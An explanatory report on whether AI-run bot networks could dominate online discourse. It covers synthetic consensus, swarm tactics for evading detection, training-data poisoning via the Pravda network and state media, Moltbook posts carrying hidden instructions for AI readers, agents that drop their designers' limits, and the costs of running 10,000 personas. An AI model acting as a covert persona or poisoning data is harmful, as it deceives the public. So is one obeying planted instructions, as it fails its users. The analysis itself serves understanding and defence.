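# Could AI bot networks take over the online information ecosystem, and how soon?

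## What is a bot network, and what would count as a takeover?

A bot is an online account or visitor that software operates without direct human control. Many bots are useful and open about what they are, such as accounts that post earthquake alerts and crawlers that visit web pages so that search engines can list them. A bot network is a set of bots under common control, or at least working towards a common end. A musician who buys 5,000 followers overnight has probably rented part of a bot network, and the same accounts may later follow other customers.

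The worry is that such networks, now that AI can write for them, could dominate what people read online and what they believe other people think. How plausible that is depends heavily on what "dominate" means, but a few other terms need defining first.

Some fake accounts are not bots, because a person runs them by hand. For example, a restaurant owner might use six fake personas to praise the restaurant. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from vast amounts of text to write, converse and follow instructions. People use one when they ask ChatGPT to soften an angry email. An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. For example, an agent asked to find a cheap train for Friday can compare fares, book a seat and add the trip to the calendar.

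An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to change what a target audience believes or does. A quarry company can run a small one without software by paying people to pose as locals who would welcome a quarry. Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people, whether software or people operate the accounts.

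### Three ways to use AI in an influence operation

Covert persuasion is much older than AI. AI changes its economics by making plausible text, translation and invented personas cheaper, according to *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026). An operator can hand AI a little of the work or nearly all of it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI-assisted content production, centrally managed networks of synthetic personas, and AI swarms.

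Suppose a firm wants to stop a town from building a bypass. With AI-assisted production, four employees ask an LLM for sixty differently worded complaints and paste them into comment sections themselves. With a managed network of personas, the firm runs 200 accounts, each with its own name, job and way of talking. A retired nurse worries about ambulances, and a cyclist worries about a path being cut off. The accounts look independent, but staff still decide each morning what they will argue. In a swarm, AI agents would run the accounts, and staff would check on them only occasionally. The agents would detect that the ambulance argument draws more replies than the one about the cycle path, share that result and move more personas onto it. They would also retire personas that other users have begun to suspect.

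Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm as several agents that coordinate around a shared aim and keep an identity, memory or role over time. The agents also adapt to what happens and divide the work among themselves with less human direction than an ordinary operation needs. Each of these five properties comes in degrees. Volume is not one of them, so a flood of AI-written posts is not in itself a swarm. Neither is a set of accounts that repost central messages on a timetable.

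The same paper also ranks these uses on four levels, splitting the most autonomous kind in two. Agents at the third level adapt their tactics, while those at the fourth also revise their intermediate goals, for instance by giving up on the bypass vote and going after the councillors who backed it. The paper calls only the fourth level a "swarm" and treats it as speculative, although agents at the third level already seem to fit the five-part definition. People who disagree about whether swarms exist yet may therefore have different levels in mind. As of October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues see no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. They expect mixtures of people and AI to come first.

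In one such mixture, "cyborg propaganda", real people use their own accounts to post material shaped by a campaign's AI. *IO Factory* (2026), a paper on simulating influence campaigns, describes the human accounts as a "delivery layer". None of these accounts is a bot, so a count of bots would miss the campaign, no matter how much of the conversation its AI had written.

### Producing a post and having it read

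On most large platforms a recommendation feed stands between writing a post and finding a reader. X (2026), the platform that used to be Twitter, describes how its "For You" feed works. The software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has responded to before. It throws out duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked. An AI model then takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different reactions, from a like or a reply to a block or a report. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

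score = sum of (weight × probability of the reaction)

Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After an adjustment that stops one author from filling the page, the highest-scoring posts make up the feed.

With invented weights of 1 for a like, 5 for a reply and −50 for a block, a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A crude advert with chances of 1%, 0.2% and 1% scores 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.50 = −0.48, so a bot gains very little by publishing it ten thousand times. When X released its code in January 2026, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* pointed out that the real weights appeared to be missing and that the training data was too, so outsiders cannot work out from the code why a particular post rose.

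Reach, the number of real people who see a piece of content, therefore depends on predicted reactions at least as much as on how much is posted. This can help bots, because even an account with no followers can find an audience if the feed recommends its posts. Feeds now rely on strangers' posts far more than they once did. In January 2025, friends' content accounted for 17% of the time users spent on Facebook and 7% on Instagram, according to evidence from a US monopoly trial summarised in Reason Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media*. The misinformation researcher Renée DiResta studied more than 100 Facebook pages full of AI-generated images with Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University. The more DiResta interacted with the pages, the more such images Facebook showed. DiResta says in Bloomberg's *Maybe AI Slop Is Killing the Internet,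 After All* (2025) that the content was being recommended as well as created.

### Where the fear comes from

Social media bots used to be fairly easy to recognise because they followed scripts and repeated themselves. In the early 2010s Filippo Menczer, an informatics professor at Indiana University, was mapping how information travels on Twitter when he found clusters of odd accounts, some of which had shared the same post thousands of times. In 2014, according to Bloomberg, he helped build BotOrNot, a tool to help people identify such accounts.

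The best-known influence operation of the decade relied on people. Staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake personas on Twitter around the 2016 US election, and the results were narrower than the operation's fame suggests. According to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and there were no detectable effects on opinions or turnout. (They add that sowing distrust was also among its aims, which those measures would not capture.)

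Suspicion that much of the internet was fake grew anyway. According to The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?*, a 2018 *New York* magazine article on the subject described YouTube employees who feared an "Inversion". They worried that fake views would become so common that the company's detection software would treat bots as normal users and real people as anomalies.

A forum user named IlluminatiPirate cited that article in 2021 in a long post that gave the "dead Internet theory" its name and its following. The user argued that the internet had "died" around 2016 or early 2017 and now had hardly any people in it. That September, *The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True* (Tiffany, 2021), an article in *The Atlantic*, brought the idea to a wide audience. It described three Twitter accounts with similar names and profile pictures that had each posted a line beginning "i hate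 texting" and ending in a wish for the reader's company. The posts drew about 16,000, 33,000 and 48,000 likes. This example helps explain the theory's appeal, because someone scrolling past can't tell whether people or scripts wrote the posts or liked them.

The theory claims that bots and copied material have crowded out people, and that the US government brought this about to manipulate the population. The first claim can be true without the second. The Facebook pages in the study by DiResta and Goldstein, for example, existed to make money. Pictures of miniature cows led to sites that pretended to sell the animals, and pictures of log cabins led to pages full of adverts. Thousands of unconnected operators, each seeking a small profit, can fill a platform this way, so a high bot count is weak evidence that anyone is in charge.

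Some respected figures now take the theory more seriously, leaving aside its alleged plot. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2025 that he had never taken it very seriously, but that "there are really a lot of LLM-run Twitter accounts now", as Fortune (2025) reported. Menczer, who had at first dismissed the theory as bunk, told Bloomberg he was "very worried", though he still didn't take it literally. The computer scientist Hal Berghel argued in January 2026 that the core of the theory had predicted a real development, the use of generative AI to mass-produce fake news and plant propaganda where other AI systems will learn from it, according to a summary by his university, UNLV. Altman's remark is only an impression, though, and his company makes such models. It also concerns the number of bots, which is one of several things a takeover could mean.

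### Four tests of a takeover

The most literal test of a takeover is whether bots produce more than half of the activity. The result depends heavily on what counts as activity. A crawler's visits add to web traffic even though it posts nothing, so bots could account for most traffic on a site where people wrote every word.

A separate kind of takeover would be one of attention, in which people spend more than half of their reading and watching time on content made by bots. Only people's time counts, so bots that open each other's posts raise view counts without changing this measure.

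Bots could also take over perceived opinion, meaning what people think others believe. The result is usually called synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, the lead author of both swarm papers, described it to UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) as "the illusion that everyone agrees, engineered at scale". The methods can be quite modest. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* lists personas that comment, ask leading questions, play on group identity or simply pose as ordinary users, until an interpretation looks spontaneous and widespread. A "more than half" threshold doesn't work here, so a better measure is how much bots add to the gap between what people think the majority believes and what it actually believes. The whole gap can't be attributed to bots, because people misjudge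 one another even without them.

The last test is whether the damage is irreversible, meaning that people and platforms cannot undo it without sacrifices they would refuse to make. Deleting the bot accounts may be the easy part, because members who have stopped believing that anyone else on a site is real may not come back when a moderator announces a clean-up.

Bots can write most of the posts on a site but few of the posts people read. Suppose a town's online forum has 1,000 members, of whom 950 are people and 50 are bots. The people write 400 posts a day in total, and the bots write 40 each, or 2,000 in total. Bots therefore produce 83% of the posts, which easily meets the output test. But the forum ranks threads by how many long-standing members have replied, so most of the bots' posts appear far down the list. Each person opens about 20 posts a day, which makes 19,000 in all, and bots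 wrote only 570 of those, or 3%.

The town is arguing about whether to close the high street to cars. 380 of the 950 people, or 40%, are in favour. When the moderator asks members to guess the figure, the average answer is 42%, so the bots have not distorted their overall picture of opinion in the town. The bots are also not hard to contain. When the moderator limits every account to five posts a day, which few people ever exceed, the bots' share of posts falls to at most 250 in 650, or 38%, before the moderator deletes any accounts.

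In a second version of the forum, each of the 50 bots writes only three posts a day, so together they produce 150 of 550 posts, or 27%. They pass for long-time residents, comment early in every thread about the high street, and agree with one another in different words. Support among the real members stays at 40%, but their average guess at that support rises to 65%. The bots now fail the output test but pass the one on perceived opinion, and the five-post limit does not affect them. Anyone watching only the volume of posts would conclude that this forum was healthier than the first.

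All four tests are harder to apply when people can leave. Menczer doubts the doomsday version of the dead Internet because people stop using a service once it is mostly junk, and companies have a strong incentive to prevent that. Suppose that 900 of the 950 people leave the noisy forum and start another that keeps the bots out. Bots would then produce nearly everything in the old forum but have almost nobody to mislead. They would have taken over the forum but hardly the town's conversation, which would have moved. They would take over the conversation too if they followed the people and the people had nowhere left to go.

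## How might bots take over, according to those who expect it?

Schroeder and colleagues describe the most detailed scenario in an article on AI swarms, published in *Science* in January 2026. Its 22 authors include the journalist Maria Ressa, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Menczer, the bot researcher who had once dismissed the dead Internet theory. They worry most about synthetic consensus, in which bots create the false impression that many people agree. Bloggers have described other routes, in which bots pose as friends or make open networks so unpleasant that people leave.

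### Synthetic consensus

In the *Science* scenario, one operator creates thousands of personas and places them in many communities. The personas behave like ordinary members until people accept them. Then they start voicing the same opinion, each in its own way, and liking one another's posts to make it look popular. Real members notice that people of all kinds seem to agree. Many move towards what they take to be the majority view, and some repeat it.

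Older botnets could attempt this too, but Schroeder and colleagues list five advances that would make a swarm much better at it:

- **Looser coordination.** Each persona could adapt to its own conversations and synchronise with a central node only now and then, which leaves investigators few commands to trace.
- **Mapping and infiltration.** Agents could work out who talks to whom, pick the communities that matter and write for each one's beliefs.
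- **Mimicry.** Detectors generally look for accounts that behave too alike to be independent. Personas with their own slang, faces and posting hours would not leave that pattern.
- **Self-improvement.** In an A/B test, an operator shows two versions of a message to similar audiences and keeps the one that works better. A swarm might run millions of small tests and spread the winners at once.
- **Constant presence.** Agents don't tire, so they could stay in a community long after an ordinary campaign would have ended, and gradually change even its vocabulary and symbols.

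The scenario works because people reasonably treat agreement as evidence. Suppose eleven residents each judge whether an old bridge is safe, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If one resident secretly writes all eleven opinions, the chance falls to 60%, even if that resident is honest. Anyone who thinks the opinions are independent will trust the answer more than they should.

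A successful swarm would therefore meet the test of perceived opinion, and could do so with a small share of the posts, like the quiet bots in the second town forum. Schroeder and colleagues add that the effect may be weaker on platforms that display likes and other signs of popularity less prominently.

Swarms could also drive real people out of public debate. A journalist or dissident might face abuse from thousands of personas that adapt to every reply and look like a spontaneous public reaction. The target may have withdrawn from public life by the time monitoring teams recognise the campaign, and deleting the accounts would not bring that person back. Harassment could therefore do irreversible damage even if bots never produced much of a platform's content.

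The article's other routes to harm are more political. Agents might give each community its own misleading version of events, making it harder for groups to find common ground. They might infer how people intend to vote and discourage some of them from turning out. In the most extreme scenario, a swarm spreads small doubts about courts, statistics offices and electoral commissions until the public will accept a postponed election as an emergency measure. This could fail at many points, because people would have to notice the doubts, believe them, go on believing them after officials responded, and then tolerate a government that took advantage. Schroeder and colleagues call all these pathways "conditional claims", which are most likely to come true where platforms put engagement above authenticity, as they think the dominant business model does today.

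### Text written for machines

An operator can also try to influence people who get their news from chatbots. "LLM grooming" means publishing material online in the hope that models will be trained on it and repeat it. A swarm does this by filling the web with chatter from fake personas, which crawlers collect and which then becomes training data for the next generation of models. Users then get the operator's claim from an assistant that seems to have no stake in the matter.

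Schroeder and colleagues say this has probably begun, and point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network, then more than 190 websites, in February 2024. The paper describes a model whose developers removed the network's pages from their training data. The sites duplicate one another's articles, are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, so the network makes more sense as a way to reach web crawlers than human readers.

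Researchers disagree about whether it works. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time in an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda articles*, another 48% of answers identified the claim as disinformation and 18% were inconclusive.

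*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure. The researchers asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 of these (5%) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the site to support the claim.

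Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. Fourteen of the 34 citations came in response to narrow questions borrowed from NewsGuard. The other 20 came in response to questions the researchers wrote to match obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. None came in response to the three questions about well-known claims that major outlets had debunked. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters.

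The gap between 33% and 5% partly reflects the choice of questions and chatbots, and 13 questions are too few to settle the matter. The two explanations are compatible. A data void explains why a chatbot picks up a dubious page, but not why somebody put the page there. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) says hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. Ridl, a site that covers Russian affairs, also argues that the findings don't conflict, and Lawfare treats both accidental exposure and deliberate grooming as causes.

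Neither audit shows that the models have learned Pravda's claims. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, including the four that Alyukov and colleagues tested, so a chatbot may have just found the claim on a Pravda page. This distinction matters for the irreversibility test because a developer can block a website from a chatbot's search results, but it is much harder to remove what a model has learned without making the model worse.

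Ordinary state media provides better evidence that published text can bias a model. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a public training dataset with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language part and roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, so the wording had spread well beyond its source.

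The researchers then gave extra training to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one rejected the label and used the term "people's democracy". The original had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, which may have made it easier to influence than a large commercial model. The main audits also date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates.

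Bots might also influence AI models through their training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text in public comments can reach training data. In the larger of the small models they tested, however, most of the text's effect faded after training to follow instructions. Planted text can therefore influence a model in principle, but it remains unproven that the Pravda network has done so.

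### False friends

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2023 that most people were worrying about the wrong kind of chatbot propaganda. Arguments against COVID vaccines, for example, were always plentiful, and their effect depended on whether people came across them. One author, Alex Berenson, had already written more of these arguments than most people would ever read, so a million bots writing like him would change little.

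Bots that approach people are harder to dismiss. Alexander, drawing on a post by the blogger Philosophy Bear, described a "Medium Bad" and a "Very Bad" scenario. In the first, chatbots pose as friendly strangers in people's replies and private messages. If someone responds, the chatbot patiently talks them through the case against vaccines, focusing on whatever they seem least sure about.

In the Very Bad scenario, half of a person's online friends are secretly bots. The person has known them for months or years and likes them, because most of what they post is very good. Every so often, one of them mentions a grandmother who died instantly after a COVID vaccine. People learn what is true and what is normal partly from their friends, so these bots would mislead them.

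The Medium Bad scenario could change many people's minds without meeting any of the four tests of a takeover. Each conversation is private, so it may change what someone believes about vaccines without changing what they think other people believe. In the Very Bad scenario, bots could easily take up half of a person's reading time and would also distort their idea of public opinion.

Alexander expects this to happen "to a very limited degree or not at all", partly because he thinks social and technical filters will keep most bots out. He also expects a backlash. If he learned that someone he had been friends with for a year was a chatbot working for Pepsi, he would never buy another can. The risk of such a backlash should deter companies with a brand to protect, but it is less likely to deter operators whom nobody can identify. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may even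 welcome exposure, because the discovery of fake accounts also spreads distrust.

His other objection is that most bots will have something to sell. People have room for only so many online friends, and he expects promoters of cryptocurrency scams to take most of the places open to bots. This would limit political propaganda, but scam bots would still count towards the attention test.

### Flooding and retreat

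When ChatGPT was still new, Lars Doucet, who comes from video game development, imagined similar sleeper accounts in *AI: Markets for Lemons, and the Great Logging Off*, an essay on the blog Fortress of Doors. The accounts would chat about knitting or trout fishing, and occasionally geopolitics, until their operator needed them all to agree about something. Doucet thought such accounts would make people start to log off, which concerned him more than what the accounts would persuade people of.

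The argument borrows an idea from economics. A "lemon" is a used car with hidden faults. Buyers who cannot tell lemons from good cars will only pay a price between what the two are worth. Owners of good cars then keep them or sell them to friends, so a higher proportion of the cars on the market are lemons. Prices fall again and more good cars disappear, until almost all the cars left are lemons.

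Bots could take over without convincing anyone of anything, by making replies to strangers a waste of time. Suppose a reply takes five minutes, and people value a conversation with a real person at fifteen minutes of their time and one with a bot at nothing. Replying is worthwhile as long as more than a third of the strangers are real. Once bots push the share of real strangers below a third, sensible people stop replying. Real strangers then get no answers and stop writing, which makes the next message even more likely to come from a bot.

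Doucet gives telephone calls as a precedent, since many people no longer answer unknown numbers. The essay's prediction is that large open networks will shrink as people move to private groups, invitation-only communities and platforms that check who is human. Doucet expects some people to spend more time offline and others to sink deeper into online entertainment. Doucet doesn't expect most people to leave, and points out that caller ID and vehicle history reports have made other lemon markets work better. Doucet also assumes that AI will get cheaper and that people will still want human company that AI can't fully replace.

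Flooding would meet the output test in the networks that people abandon, and the irreversibility test too if they stayed away after a clean-up. But the bots would get little attention there because few people would remain, as in the town forum that 900 members left. People would lose a shared place to meet strangers. Alexander nearly blocked a woman who had sent him a friend request because she looked like a spambot, but then she mentioned his blog. He expects to block more people like her as chatbots improve.

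Schroeder and colleagues also foresee a retreat into private channels, and add that users may start accusing real people of being bots. But they doubt that many people will leave the big platforms, because so much of social, political and economic life depends on them. They expect platforms to act before too many users leave, but only to reduce bots to a tolerable level, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. If so, open networks might stay unpleasant for a long time but keep most of their users.

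### Governments and incumbents

The blogger Philosophy Bear worried that the wealthy would command "vast armies of bots" because powerful computers cost money. The blogger thought that charging users a fee to keep bots out would not solve this, because it would make the internet less democratic in another way.

Alexander argues that bots would probably mostly reinforce official views and drown out dissent. News stories about propaganda bots tend to feature vaccine disinformation, which governments, social media companies and AI companies all want to suppress. The side with far more supporters and far more help from those institutions seems likelier to win a race to use the technology. For readers who find this hard to imagine in the United States, he points to China, where the government already pays people to post propaganda.

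He supports this with a study in which 83.1% of bots' tweets about climate change favoured activism and 16.9% were sceptical. This figure alone is weak evidence of an establishment advantage. If people's tweets divided in much the same way, the bots would have added to the number of tweets without changing the balance between the two sides.

Those who already have influence might also gain without running any bots. When AI-written posts fill a feed, according to Schroeder and colleagues, users and ranking software may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame as signs of trustworthiness. This would favour celebrities, politicians and big brands over unknown people with something useful to say. The effect could be good if the trusted voices were accountable news organisations. According to the state media study by Waight and colleagues, governments that control the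 press can also shape what chatbots learn by publishing a great deal and censoring their critics. The researchers believe this influence has been unintentional so far, but expect governments to see the opportunity.

This scenario could meet the test of perceived opinion, because dissenters would look rarer than they are. It might also be irreversible, because domestic political elites would be reluctant to restrict a tool that helps them. The *Science* article observes that these elites are among the most prolific sources of manipulation. A government would have more reason to act against a foreign operation.

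### Agents that nobody steers

In all of these scenarios, an operator uses the bots to pursue a goal. Schroeder and colleagues also consider a case in which the operator loses control. Agents that interact for long enough might develop their own norms and divide up work among themselves. Once enough agents adopted a new norm, it could spread to the rest and lead them to abandon limits that their designers had set. Investigators would have no commands to trace, and the operator might not know how to stop the agents.

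Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, seemed to offer a glimpse of this when it opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic groups called "submolts", while people are invited only to watch. Many of the agents are also used elsewhere, for example as personal assistants or coding agents. The site's homepage soon showed 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). On those figures, over four in ten registered agents cannot have written a post.

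The agents discussed their tasks, the people they worked for ("my human") and the novelty of having an audience. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) recounts that some observers spoke of a possible "liftoff" moment. One early craze was "Crustafarianism", a mock religion concerned with memory and identity. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cautions that public traces alone cannot show how much of it came from the agents and how much from people prompting them.

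Researchers who looked more closely found little social life. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that agents hardly ever argued or returned one another's attention, and that their votes were a poor guide to quality. An agent's stated identity rarely predicted what it did. Much of the activity was commercial. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranked agents by how often they connected agents that would otherwise have been far apart in the network. The top 15 included an agent that helped others launch their own crypto tokens, one that handled tips in a currency called MOLT and one that offered cryptocurrency research. Alexander's prediction about crypto had come partly true, but the potential customers on the site were also bots.

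People had more influence on Moltbook than its premise suggests. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop. But *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had bypassed the checks meant to admit only agents, and had posted high-volume spam and messages with hidden instructions to any AI that read them. Even genuine agents followed files in which owners set the agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules. Some owners probably specified almost everything, while others left a lot open. Since agents did not have to link their accounts to an owner, nobody has a reliable figure for the share of Moltbook's content that humans prompted.

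*Form Without Function* found that behaviour across Moltbook changed overnight when hard rules in the agents' instructions changed, while gentler guidance had almost no effect. Other traits persisted, including a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary, and the paper attributes these to the underlying models. So far, the agents look more like a large group of similar programs that respond to whoever edits their instructions than a society escaping control. This is weak evidence about agents with better memory and goals of their own, which most Moltbook agents lacked.

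Moltbook met the output test because it was meant to have no human authors. It did not come close to meeting the other tests, because people could close the page and keep talking elsewhere. For bots to take over without anyone steering them, agents like Moltbook's would have to enter the places where people talk and keep acting together when their owners wanted them to stop.

### Mali and Ethiopia

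How much harm such a network could do depends on who is there to check its claims. Schroeder and colleagues explore this in their October 2026 paper on Africa, which imagines governments and armed groups in Mali and Ethiopia gaining access to swarm-like systems. They chose Mali because it seems especially exposed and don't present it as typical of the continent.

In Mali, the army, its armed opponents and foreign powers already spread competing accounts of a long conflict, and professional journalists find it hard to sort them out. In one survey, about 68% of journalists and media workers said they worried about censorship or censored themselves. Citizens fill the gap with reports from conflict zones that often nobody can verify at the time. Fake witnesses generated by AI could imitate those reports, and few newsrooms could expose them.

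The online community is also small enough for a modest operation to matter. An earlier study of Twitter identified 56,505 Malian accounts. On a global platform, 5,000 convincing personas would be negligible, but if they joined a community of that size, they would make up about 8% of it.

Low internet use limits the danger somewhat. In 2025 only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region were online, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio is the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries that the pollster Afrobarometer surveyed. But the people who are online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders. A radio host might mistake a consensus faked by bots on social media for national opinion and discuss it on air, which could give the same false impression to listeners who are offline. Those listeners would have no profile or posting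 history to examine, and a correction published online might never reach them.

Ethiopia's government is already good at organising online influence. It has a "media army", pays activists and influencers, and mobilises supporters abroad. It often aims to keep public debate on its preferred subjects by crowding out others. AI-generated images, videos and songs in favour of Ethiopian access to the Red Sea have circulated on X and TikTok, with some help from former officials and pro-government accounts. Most of the organisation needed for the incumbents' scenario is already in place, and AI agents could take over parts of the work while people continued to supply the strategy and local knowledge.

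A shortage of data makes LLMs perform worse in many African languages than in English, so a fully automated campaign in Amharic or Oromo might be easier to detect. The shortage also weakens the software that platforms use to find coordinated accounts and hate speech, and platforms have rarely made African countries a priority. Attackers probably have the easier task, since a few hired speakers can correct one campaign's posts, while a platform has to monitor every conversation in the language.

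A platform may be unable to protect the public conversation even if it catches a government's fake accounts. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended a network of accounts linked to the government. The government responded by blocking Facebook.

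## What does an AI-run bot network need, and which parts has AI made cheap?

Carrying out one of these scenarios requires accounts, believable identities, content, coordination, distribution to real readers and feedback on what works. LLMs have made written content almost free and have made identities and coordination cheaper. They have done much less to lower the price of accounts or attract readers.

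### Accounts

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone to check that a person is signing up. Vendors get round this by keeping racks of SIM cards to receive the codes, which they then sell. AI did not create this trade, since NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, described an open market in fake accounts and text-message activation before ChatGPT existed.

Researchers at Cambridge now track the prices for more than 500 platforms in their Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which uses data from four large vendors at a time. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, their paper in *Science*, analyses the data for the year to July 2025. A code cost $0.10 on average for X or Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author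 of the paper, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

Accounts cost more to register in some countries than in others. The average verification code cost $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the United States, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. Governments can therefore make accounts scarcer, although an operator can often register an account in a country where codes are cheap and use it elsewhere.

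This is harder on Telegram and WhatsApp, where an account's phone number reveals its country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They suspect the increases came from influence operations buying local numbers, which seems plausible, but a price rise doesn't show who the buyers were.

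The advertised price of a code can also understate its real cost. When researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, codes from one big provider worked 21% of the time, and those from another more than 90% of the time. If a vendor gives no refunds, a ten-cent code that works 21% of the time costs about 48 cents per verified account. The more reliable codes generally come from physical SIM cards, which need large banks of phones.

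Some suppliers make accounts long before anyone uses them. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes more than 575,000 mass-produced Facebook accounts, most of them made in Pakistan. Software created them in bursts, and most then sat unused, apparently so that they would look old and legitimate when needed. Meta thinks one group probably made them for others to use, though it can't rule out a single operator. It disabled the accounts as part of the supply chain for scams and did not classify them as an influence operation.

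The Pakistan accounts show that someone can create fake accounts in enormous numbers and still lose them all at once. Their Hindi names exposed them as fake. Software had apparently assembled the names without regard to how Hindi works, and Meta compares one of them to calling somebody "SSSSS KKKKK". An LLM could easily have avoided that mistake.

### Believable identities

A convincing persona used to need a person to write its biography, find photographs and remember what it had said last month. Human operators were convincing but slow and expensive. *IO Factory* notes that scripted bots were much cheaper but poor at conversation.

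AI has removed much of that trade-off. Meta found generative AI in use in every influence network covered by its August report. The simplest use was generating a profile picture, but some operators now produce "full-stack synthetic personas" with matching photographs, videos, biographies and even research articles. One Russian network created a think tank called the International Burke Institute, supposedly based in Israel, and gave it a supposed index of countries' independence. Another operation targeted Armenians abroad using a persona called Ani, who was probably AI-generated. She was presented as a 25-year-old who divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan and promised honest opinions about Armenia.

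A persona's posting history and relationships are harder to produce. A model can invent ten years of someone's life in seconds, but a new account has no old posts to support the story. In a town forum, other members may ask which street the newcomer lives on, or expect to meet them at the next council meeting. AI-generated personas are therefore most useful where people expect to deal with strangers.

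### Content

In 2022, about €10 bought 200 fake comments for a typical social media post, according to a study cited by the University of Cambridge. To see how far the cost of writing has fallen, imagine a network of 10,000 personas that each write 20 posts a day. Before each post, the model reads the persona's description and the conversation so far, which total 1,500 tokens (the small pieces of text that LLMs process). It then writes 100 tokens, or about 75 words. In a day, the network reads 300 million tokens and writes 20 million.

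DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, makes an open-weight model called V4.1 Flash. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists nine companies that run it for customers in late 2026. DeepSeek's own peak price is $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, so the daily bill would be:

(300 × $0.30) + (20 × $1.20) = $90 + $24 = $114

The cheapest host on the list would charge about $50. The table compares these amounts with the price of 10,000 account verifications. It also includes Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open-weight model, at the price listed in the University of Florida's *Gemma 4 31b*.

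| Illustrative cost for 10,000 personas | Unit price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Text from V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek at peak | $0.30 read, $1.20 written | $114 a day |
| Text from V4.1 Flash, cheapest host | $0.14 read, $0.42 written | $50 a day |
| Text from Gemma 4 31B | $0.12 read, $0.36 written | $43 a day |
| Accounts on X | $0.10 each | $1,000 once |
| Accounts on Telegram | $0.89 each | $8,900 once |
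| Accounts on WhatsApp | $1.02 each | $10,200 once |

At $114 a day, total spending on text would exceed the initial cost of the X accounts after about nine days. If X removed the average account sooner than that, replacing accounts would cost more than writing for them. For WhatsApp accounts, the threshold would be about three months.

At the 2022 price, 200,000 comments would have cost just over $10,000 a day, roughly 90 times the cost of writing them with AI. The 2022 price also covered the accounts and the work of posting, so this comparison overstates the savings a little. Even so, an operator who had to ration comments in 2022 would have little reason to do so now.

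The example excludes images and video, and assumes that the model writes each post without reasoning first. If it wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning each time, the bill would rise to $354 a day. Prices can also go up. In August, DeepSeek raised the price of text generated by an earlier model, V4 Flash, from $0.28 to as much as $1.32 per million tokens (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The network's text would have cost $158 a day at the peak rates then listed in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. DeepSeek cut its prices in September, when it introduced V4.1 Flash. None of these changes would matter much to a campaign that could afford the accounts.

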